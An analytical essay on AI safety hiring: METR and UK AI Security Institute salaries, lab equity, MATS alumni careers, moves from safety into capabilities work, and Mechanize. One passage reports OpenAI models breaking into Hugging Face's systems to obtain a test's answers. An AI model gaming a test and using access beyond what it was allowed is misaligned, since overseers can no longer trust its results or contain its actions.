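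In May 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By December 2025, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertised the two jobs together at $250,000 to $450,000, with a $21,000 referral bonus. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gave the same range in March 2026. By June, METR (2026) had raised the range to $285,548–$503,116 and was open to paying "much higher" salaries to exceptional researchers.

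The bottom of the range is 59% higher than for the 2024 engineering job, and the top is 20% higher. METR had offered up to $555,000 for one job in 2024, so $503,000 was not a record. Security specialists can earn more than researchers. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listed up to $579,000, and in *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) mocked a similar range for a cyberattack investigator.

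METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and this seems accurate. Its top research salary is slightly higher than the $500,000 Anthropic advertises for alignment science.

### Talent or money

Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger, and that it could raise the money but couldn't find the people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limits how many questions it can study.

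If METR can't find enough people at $500,000, it could offer more. If it faced the same elasticity of labour supply as the government programme in Mexico, about 2.15, it could double its number of recruits by raising pay 38%, which would take its top research salary to about $695,000. Recruiting five times as many people would require a top salary of about $1.06 million. The raises needed are probably larger than these, because far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model than the thousands in Mexico who could do the job on offer there.

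A raise at METR can also attract someone from another safety organisation, which helps METR but leaves the field with the same number of researchers. Barnes's claim is therefore more convincing about the whole field than about METR alone. With enough money, METR could probably hire more people from the labs, but money can't quickly produce more people with the right skills.

Demand for those skills is growing. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of AI companies' safety practices and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin found that there aren't enough skilled people to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

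Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks clear regulation might persuade more lab employees to join METR, even though it offers no stock. This is plausible because researchers do more good when their reports could stop a release than when companies can ignore them. The same salary might then attract more people who care about safety.

### What equity adds to the gap

METR competes with the labs on salary but offers nothing in place of their shares. The labs don't publish the size of their share grants, so outsiders can't calculate the typical pay gap. The table uses an invented example in which a METR researcher and a lab researcher both earn a $500,000 salary, and the lab researcher also gets $4 million of shares that vest over four years. It leaves out tax and assumes the share price changes soon after the grant.

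| Lab's share price | Lab researcher's yearly pay | METR pay as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | $1 million | 50% |
| Stays the same | $1.5 million | 33% |
| Doubles | $2.5 million | 20% |

Anthropic's early employees did far better than the last row, but someone who joins after the listing has less reason to expect such gains, because the share price already reflects the company's success. Anthropic's shares also fell sharply in their first two weeks. A cautious person with a family might value $1 million of lab shares at much less than $1 million in cash.

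To give each of its 35 staff $1 million a year in place of lab equity, METR would need another $35 million a year. Donors fund METR, but it refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. That excludes the Anthropic staff who have pledged billions of dollars of stock, some of whom would presumably like to pay for independent evaluations.

The refusal and the lack of equity both protect METR's independence, but not completely. The labs still give METR free access to their models. Ottenheimer complains that METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's donated credits to investigate an incident at the company, and that OpenAI could remove passages from the report. Recruits from the labs may also still own vested shares in companies they evaluate. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

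### What governments pay

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department and tests frontier models before and after release. Its *Misuse Red Team* posting was for researchers who try to break the safeguards on AI models, and had a deadline of September 2026. The table compares it with METR's research job and an AI security research post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The dollar figures use an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound.

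| Employer | Advertised salary | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $285,548–$503,116 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | $85,000–$189,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,465 | $59,000–$67,000 |

A November 2026 list of vacancies includes a permanent job in fundamental AI research at the Alan Turing Institute for £96,000 to £115,000, which is near the bottom of the institute's range for research.

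The AI Security Institute can pay £145,000 only by paying outside the normal pay scale. At its top level, it adds a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. According to the institute's *Careers* page, staff can spend the allowance like any other pay, but the government's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. At the top level that contribution is worth about £21,600 a year, which narrows the gap with METR a little.

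The top salary was already £145,000 in April 2025, according to a copy of an earlier advertisement on the job board Jobijoba. The base has since risen by £5,835, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the only gain is a bigger pension contribution. Anthropic's highest advertised salary for alignment science rose by almost half between January and March 2026.

Governments can also lose candidates by being slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) notes that people with these skills normally expect to start work within a week of applying. British civil service jobs are normally open to everyone in a fair competition, which takes longer. In 2024 the institute asked for exceptions, and the commission let it hire a small number of specialists faster, provided they went through several technical and behavioural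 interviews. The commission later allowed more such appointments and extended the approach to other organisations.

For the right person, the institute partly makes up for its lower pay with access to unreleased models from several labs, direct contact with the prime minister's office and opportunities to publish. Sauermann and Roach's surveys of PhD candidates suggest that some able scientists would give up a lot of salary to publish, though others would give up none.

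Someone who turns down a lab job to join the AI Security Institute gives up a lot of money, but a researcher who moves there from the Turing security post gets a raise of at least 26%.

### The case for low pay, and against it

People in effective altruism argued about nonprofit salaries in 2022, when wealthy donors had enabled the movement's organisations to pay much more. Critics worried that good pay would attract people who didn't share the movement's aims, look self-serving to outsiders, and make it harder for staff to admit that their own project wasn't worth funding. Supporters replied that the problems were urgent, that able people were scarce, and that underpaying them would lose more than it saved. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that November wiped out the fortune of one of the biggest donors, but the disagreement remained. Rising lab pay has made losing people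 much more damaging for AI safety nonprofits.

A hypothetical example shows why both sides are partly right. A nonprofit wants to hire 50 people. One hundred able researchers want the job mainly for its mission, but only 30 of them can afford to live on $120,000. Another 100, equally able, will work for anyone who pays $300,000.

At $120,000, the nonprofit hires 30 people, all of them committed, and leaves 20 positions empty. At $300,000, it fills all 50 positions, but if it chooses at random, only 25 of its staff are committed. If it screens well enough for two-thirds of its recruits to be committed, it gets 33 committed staff, three more than at $120,000, though a third of its staff are there for the money.

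The low salary in this example also excludes 70 committed people. Some might have children or student debt, while the 30 who apply might have savings or rich parents. Low pay therefore selects partly for wealth, which has nothing to do with how much someone cares about AI risk. Debt similarly led some American law students to take corporate jobs without necessarily changing their values.

When an AI safety nonprofit pays badly, many of the most capable people it excludes can join a lab instead, so it may be strengthening the companies it wants to keep in check. That isn't always bad for safety, because these people may do excellent work on a lab's safety team, but they can no longer judge the lab as outsiders.

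METR's pay avoids much of this trade-off. It pays $285,548 or more, so almost anyone can afford to work there, whatever their savings. Anyone who turns down a lab for METR still gives up equity, so the job still screens for people who care about something other than money, at least among applicants who could get a lab job. But a programmer who could earn only $200,000 elsewhere would get a large raise by joining METR.

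Such a person could also become dependent on the salary. Someone earning $400,000 at METR who expects $200,000 in their next job has a strong incentive to believe that METR's work is valuable and to avoid offending their manager. This is a version of the critics' worry from 2022, and it can lock people in even without equity. It's less worrying than lab equity in one respect, because METR's staff don't get richer when a lab releases a dangerous model instead of delaying it.

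### People who chose to work outside the labs

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible, and he doesn't mention pay.

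METR's salaries might make moves like Benton's possible, but this move doesn't show that they mattered, because Benton might have gone anyway. Anyone who leaves Anthropic for METR forfeits unvested shares but keeps a similar salary, so the move costs much less than it would if METR paid $120,000.

Others chose not to join the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar of Stanford warn that AI expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Their friends and colleagues have left universities for the labs, where staff use models months ahead of those available to the public. As more professors and students follow, society may lose the people who understand AI well enough to govern it. Frazier teaches law at the University of Texas, and his argument applies to policy experts as much as to engineers.

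Geoffrey Irving, formerly the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, has argued that taking a unique senior post outside the labs can matter more than being one more senior hire inside. His argument depends on who would otherwise get the job. For example, if a senior researcher would do work worth 100 units at a lab and the next candidate would do work worth 90, taking the lab job adds 10 units. At a government institute, the same researcher might do work worth only 60 units, but if the next candidate would manage 30, taking that job adds 30.

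This argument is strong for a few senior people, but weaker if the lab's safety team is also short of good candidates. The labs also have better resources. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that much safety research, including work on interpretability and on supervising systems smarter than people, benefits from direct access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. METR and the AI Security Institute can test some models before release, which narrows the gap, but they need the labs' cooperation.

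Lab pay can influence people who work elsewhere. Someone at a nonprofit who hopes to join a lab one day has a reason not to criticise it. If the nonprofit paid better, they would have less to lose by speaking out, so higher nonprofit salaries might encourage honest criticism of labs as well as attract more staff.

### Testing whether METR's pay changed its applicants

METR has published no figures showing whether higher salaries changed who applies. To find out, it would need to compare people who applied before and after a raise on their work test scores, previous pay, prior involvement in AI risk, and whether they had offers from labs. It should also record why people turned down its offers.

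METR probably already has some of this information. Its hiring process can include take-home tests, behavioural interviews and a paid trial of about two days in the office, and METR could compare the records from these across years.

Applicants' past involvement in AI safety would be hard to measure. A METR employee once estimated that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining, while a critic named 14 who had been involved in the field for years. Both could be right, because many of the 14 had been students, grantmakers or part-time researchers. METR also tries not to hire people away from other good safety work, so a drop in experienced recruits might reflect that policy rather than its pay.

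It is hard to tell whether the pay increase between March and June 2026 attracted more applicants, because METR became much better known soon afterwards. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. METR then helped investigate. Many people may have applied because of the news rather than the money.

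Comparing METR with the AI Security Institute would help isolate the effect of pay, since the institute's top salary stayed the same. If applications rose by 60% at METR and 40% at the institute, the extra 20 percentage points might be due to pay. But the incident probably drew more attention to METR than to the institute, so even this comparison could exaggerate the effect of pay.

An experiment would be better. METR could write to 1,000 qualified engineers and randomly choose whether each message opened with the salary or the mission, much as the Zambian posters emphasised either careers or community. It couldn't hide the pay from half its applicants, because California requires employers of its size to print salary ranges in job advertisements, so everyone would see the same salary before applying. METR could then compare who applied and how they did in its tests. Because it has so few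 positions to fill, it would learn much more about its applicants than about the people it hired.

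## From safety to capabilities: what careers show

If lab pay leads people from safety into capabilities work, the effect should appear in the careers of people who trained for safety. Several fellowships have tracked their former fellows. About 80% seem to stay in safety, and between 1% and 10% go into capabilities work, depending on the source. None of the figures show whether pay influenced these choices.

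### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers. It has had 446 fellows so far, according to its advertisement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports an older, more detailed survey of people from the first four MATS programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46%), 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned system could do. Another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

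About 85 alumni didn't answer the MATS survey, and people who had left safety had less reason to answer it. If 15 of those 85 were working on capabilities, the true share of alumni in capabilities work would have been 10%.

A more recent figure suggests the share may really be about that high. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS wrote that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80% work in safety, then 10% work on capabilities and 10% do something else. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to 1. More alumni may have moved into capabilities work since then, as lab pay rose. But the newer data may also include people who didn't answer the survey, and the commenter didn't explain how MATS classified alumni.

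MATS's latest survey can't settle whether people move from safety to capabilities work. MATS got 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from engaged and successful alumni. It reported that every respondent from one recent group worked at a frontier lab and that 94% of the same group worked at an AI safety organisation. Both figures can be right only if a lab can count as a safety organisation, in which case they don't separate safety from capabilities work.

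Other fellowships seem to have similar results. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs but not on safety teams. Clay had no formal definition of safety work and judged it partly by eye, and some of the people were still doing a fellowship.

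Many of the 647 had also trained for policy, so few capabilities teams would want them. At most, if all 30 people came from MATS, they would make up 14% of its fellows. But some of the 30 may be lawyers or policy staff, and the count leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

Fellows who aren't working in safety may not have found a job. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 people who extended their time in the programme. Within five months, 61% worked on safety full-time and another 22% did some safety-related work. But 17% had no job yet, and 6% were building skills in ordinary industry. Law graduates who drift away from public interest work can also have trouble finding a job.

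### What would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 engineers attend a safety fellowship and 10 end up in capabilities work. The fellowship's effect depends on how many would have done so without it. If 40 would have, the fellowship kept 30 out, but if only 5 would have, it sent 5 in. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of these programmes, criticises the 2024 MATS survey for having no comparison group, and found no estimate of how many people would have entered the field anyway.

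Testimonials don't help with this. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* contains twelve accounts by people who were helped by its Cambridge fellowship, and these are unlikely to include anyone who regretted it.

MATS could better estimate how its programme affects careers by using data it already collects. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and mentors ranked the finalists before MATS offered roughly 120 places. The last people to get an offer should be much like the first people on the waiting list, so any later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. To study pay, MATS would also have to record which jobs each person was offered and at what salary.

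### Who counts as working on safety

Only three people in the 2024 survey chose "capabilities" to describe their work, and two of them answered too late for the published statistics. Including them would raise the share of capabilities workers from 1.4% to about 4%.

One of the three was at an incubator working on startups meant to improve AI safety, which most people in the field wouldn't call capabilities work. Another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was on Anthropic's pre-training team. A strict definition of capabilities work would include only the third person, while a loose one would include all three.

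Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has an even looser definition of capabilities work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". People often compare capabilities research to making a plane's engine faster and safety research to steering it. Kidd argued that once people can steer the plane, more of them want to fly in it, and then somebody builds a faster engine.

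Kidd's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots useful, which brought money and talent into the whole industry. He is undecided whether it did more harm than good.

If all safety work counts as capabilities work, nobody can drift from one to the other, so his definition is no use for measuring that change in people's careers. But the example shows that a researcher can speed up AI progress a great deal without changing jobs, motives or salary.

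Some critics of the labs count much of their safety teams' work as capabilities work, because they think it enables or excuses building more powerful models. In their view, a fellow who joins Anthropic's alignment team has already moved from safety to capabilities, and high pay is an obvious possible reason. MATS would count the same fellow as a success. More career data won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether safety research at a lab makes the world safer.

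### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

The career move that most openly angered people in AI safety was to a new startup rather than a frontier lab. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. All three had been researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and forecasts its effects. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, and Barnett had already left it. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that this was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI and added, "You are a traitor".

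Mechanize clearly does capabilities work. iFeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) explains that the company builds simulated software jobs in which AI agents add features and debug unfamiliar code. The system grades the agents, and developers use the grades to train them. One of its tests gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console, from scratch.

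It's less clear that the founders ever did safety work. People can measure AI progress because they fear it, welcome it or find it interesting. Elmore's word "traitor" implies that the three once shared her aims. If they hadn't, their move wasn't a drift away from safety, though donors who funded Epoch to reduce AI risk could still feel that their money had trained people for capabilities work.

The founders had a chance to get rich. Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. By August, Google was in talks to license its technology and hire some of its staff in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) puts the company at 35 people, so the deal would be worth about $43 million per employee, although investors would take a share. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google completed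 the deal in September and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind since August.

In 2025, however, none of them could count on this, because they were leaving secure jobs for a company that might fail. Even a 10% chance of $100 million is worth $10 million on average, more than most nonprofit researchers earn in a lifetime, so money could have been a strong motive. But the founders also argued that automating work would create enormous value. That belief would have given them a reason to start the company whatever it paid, though the chance of making $100 million also gave them a motive to believe it.

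The best evidence would be what the three wrote before they had a company to promote. If they already thought the benefits of fast automation outweighed its dangers, the money probably didn't change their minds, though it may have led them to act on that view.

High salaries may have mattered more to the people Mechanize hired. Mechanize's *Software Engineer* (2026) offers a base salary of $350,000, plus equity and bonuses that can exceed the salary for top performers. The base matches the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers, and most nonprofits would struggle to match it. However, there is no evidence that Mechanize's engineers would otherwise have worked on safety.

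### Five ways to drift

People in the field have suggested several ways a safety researcher could end up in capabilities work, and only some of these depend on high pay.

Motivated reasoning is the explanation that depends most on pay. A researcher with $3 million of unvested shares has a reason to find the lab's safety plans convincing. Because so much work advances both safety and capabilities, they can also easily persuade themselves that a project that mostly makes the model more powerful is good for safety. But labs advertise similar salaries for both kinds of work, so the money mainly encourages people to think well of the lab as a whole.

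Most people at a lab probably worry less about AI than someone who comes from the safety community, and over a few years the newcomer's views are likely to move towards their colleagues'. This would happen even at a lab that paid badly, but high pay contributes by getting people to join and, through lock-in, by keeping them there longer.

Safety training can also prepare people for capabilities work. When the 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30). Capabilities teams want both, which makes a move possible, and pay can make it attractive, especially for someone at a nonprofit. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without any stipend. This may reflect commitment to safety, but some may have seen MATS as a sensible investment in a well-paid career.

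An employer can also redirect safety researchers or their work to capabilities. A lab that is late with a model might ask its safety researchers to help finish it, or use a technique they invented to make the next one more capable. This can happen without any change in the researchers' pay or motives. High pay matters here only because someone who refuses could lose their job and unvested shares.

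Two teams can advertise the same salary range, $350,000 to $850,000, and still differ in how quickly people rise through it. If managers mostly promote people whose work improves the product, an ambitious safety researcher will choose projects that do that, perhaps without ever joining a capabilities team. The advertised range would not show this incentive.

An invented example shows why it matters which of these causes people to move. Suppose 100 safety researchers join a lab, and each year 6% of those still in safety move to capabilities work. Reassignment accounts for 3 percentage points, colleagues' influence for 2 and the hope of promotion for 1. After four years, 22 people have moved. If the lab eliminated that last point by removing the financial reward for promotion, 19 would still have moved. In this example, high pay mainly affects how many people join the lab.

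Researchers could find the real proportions by surveying people who have moved from safety to capabilities work about who first suggested the move, whether their pay rose, and whether they had already become less worried about AI.

### The argument about joining a lab

Elmore thinks nobody should work for the labs. Her reason is that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they will change their colleagues. Almost everyone who joins a lab to make it safer expects to influence others more than others influence them, and some of them must be wrong.

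Anthropic's founders had great influence over the people who joined later. Someone who joins a company of 5,000 people today has much less, and even OpenAI's senior safety staff failed to get safety work the priority they wanted before many of them left in 2024.

People who defend joining a lab point to what they can do there and afterwards. One former fellow in the 2024 MATS survey was about to join a team at Anthropic that deliberately creates misbehaving models to study them. The fellow cited useful research that could shape safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, experience with the most advanced models, career capital and savings. A high salary can also fund other people's safety research.

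Kidd thinks the case for joining a lab depends on the research. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a lot of excellent work on how models function uses freely available models, which are about as good as the best models of a year or so earlier. Studying how a weak model can supervise a stronger one probably requires access to frontier models. So a researcher who wants to study how models function has less reason to join a lab than one who wants to study supervision.

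Opponents reply that anyone good enough for a lab to hire could already do good research elsewhere. That seems right for experienced researchers, but it doesn't address the point about savings or access. Those benefits don't resolve Elmore's objection either, because someone could leave a lab after four years with $2 million and excellent skills but still trust their former employer far too much.

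Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has a similar concern about the programmes that bring people into the field. Commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he suggested asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places "where the incentives will point towards building more powerful AI systems". By that test, a fellowship could keep 80% of its alumni in safety roles and still do harm if most of those roles are at labs.

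Another comment there defends the fellowships with made-up numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 graduates into each field, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a good argument if the ratio is what matters, but if safety research needs a certain number of years, the extra 500 capabilities researchers could still do harm by leaving less time for it.

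### Jay Bailey's promise

Jay Bailey was considering a safety job at a frontier lab and wanted to limit how much the pay affected his judgement. He promised himself and several people close to him that, if he took such a job, he would give away everything it paid above what he could have earned in a less lucrative one. For example, if a nonprofit offered him $150,000 and a lab offered $450,000, he would donate $300,000 a year, ignoring tax.

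He made the promise as a precaution, since he lived well below his means and didn't think money was affecting him. Almost at once, he felt much less interested in the lab job, though he didn't yet have an offer.

This is one person's report of a feeling. Even with the promise, he could have done the same research at the lab, and $300,000 a year would have gone to good causes. If he had wanted the money only to do good with it, the promise should have made no difference. Part of the job's appeal must have been having the money himself, unless making the promise put him off for some other reason, such as making him think harder about the risks.

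In the model from the Zambian study, Bailey's promise makes his pay equal to what he could earn elsewhere, so he should take the lab job only if he prefers the work. Unlike a pay cut, the promise doesn't require the lab's agreement or drive away other candidates.

The promise has some gaps. If Bailey planned to donate his shares in the lab, as Anthropic's founders do, he would still have a reason to want them to rise. After five years it would be hard to estimate what he would have earned elsewhere, and he might be tempted to guess high. He invited people to ask him in public whether he was keeping the promise, which would make it harder to break quietly. But the promise can't protect him from the influence of colleagues or the prestige of the job, and it wouldn't affect a move from safety to capabilities at the same salary.

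Others have proposed measures that might help with these problems. A new employee could keep most of their friends outside the lab, so that they wouldn't lose their social life if they left. Before starting, they could also list the actions by the lab that would make them resign, and show the list to someone who will remind them of it.

Bailey recommends his approach only for jobs where money might reward a person for doing harm. For other jobs, he thinks wanting to earn more is fine, and giving away every extra dollar would usually be a mistake because it removes the incentive to earn it.

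### Concern inside the labs

High pay doesn't reliably stop lab employees from worrying about AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter, and some highly paid researchers have challenged their own executives. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

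This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry about pay. Many of these people own shares that would probably lose value if training paused, and they evidently haven't convinced themselves that they are safe. The evidence is weaker on how common such concern is, because "many" is vague and Axios relied on people inside the companies who were willing to talk. The letter has about a quarter as many signatories as Anthropic alone has employees, so they must be a minority of lab employees overall. But some of those who didn't sign may have agreed with it and kept quiet because of their equity.

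Some forms of dissent are also riskier than others. A company can't easily punish 1,300 people for signing the same letter, and talking to a reporter anonymously is fairly safe. A researcher who confronts an executive alone puts their job and unvested shares at more risk, so a confrontation is better evidence that money hasn't kept them quiet.

None of this shows what work these people do. Someone can sign a letter about the dangers of AI while working to make models more powerful. They may think their lab is more careful than its rivals, or that resigning would change nothing. A safety researcher who joins a pre-training team and remains just as worried about AI has still moved into capabilities work, but would appear among the worried employees in a report like the one from Axios.

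Pay could therefore affect what people do more than what they believe. Someone with the signatories' job histories could check how many started in safety roles, how many have since moved to capabilities teams, and whether those who moved had more unvested equity than those who stayed.
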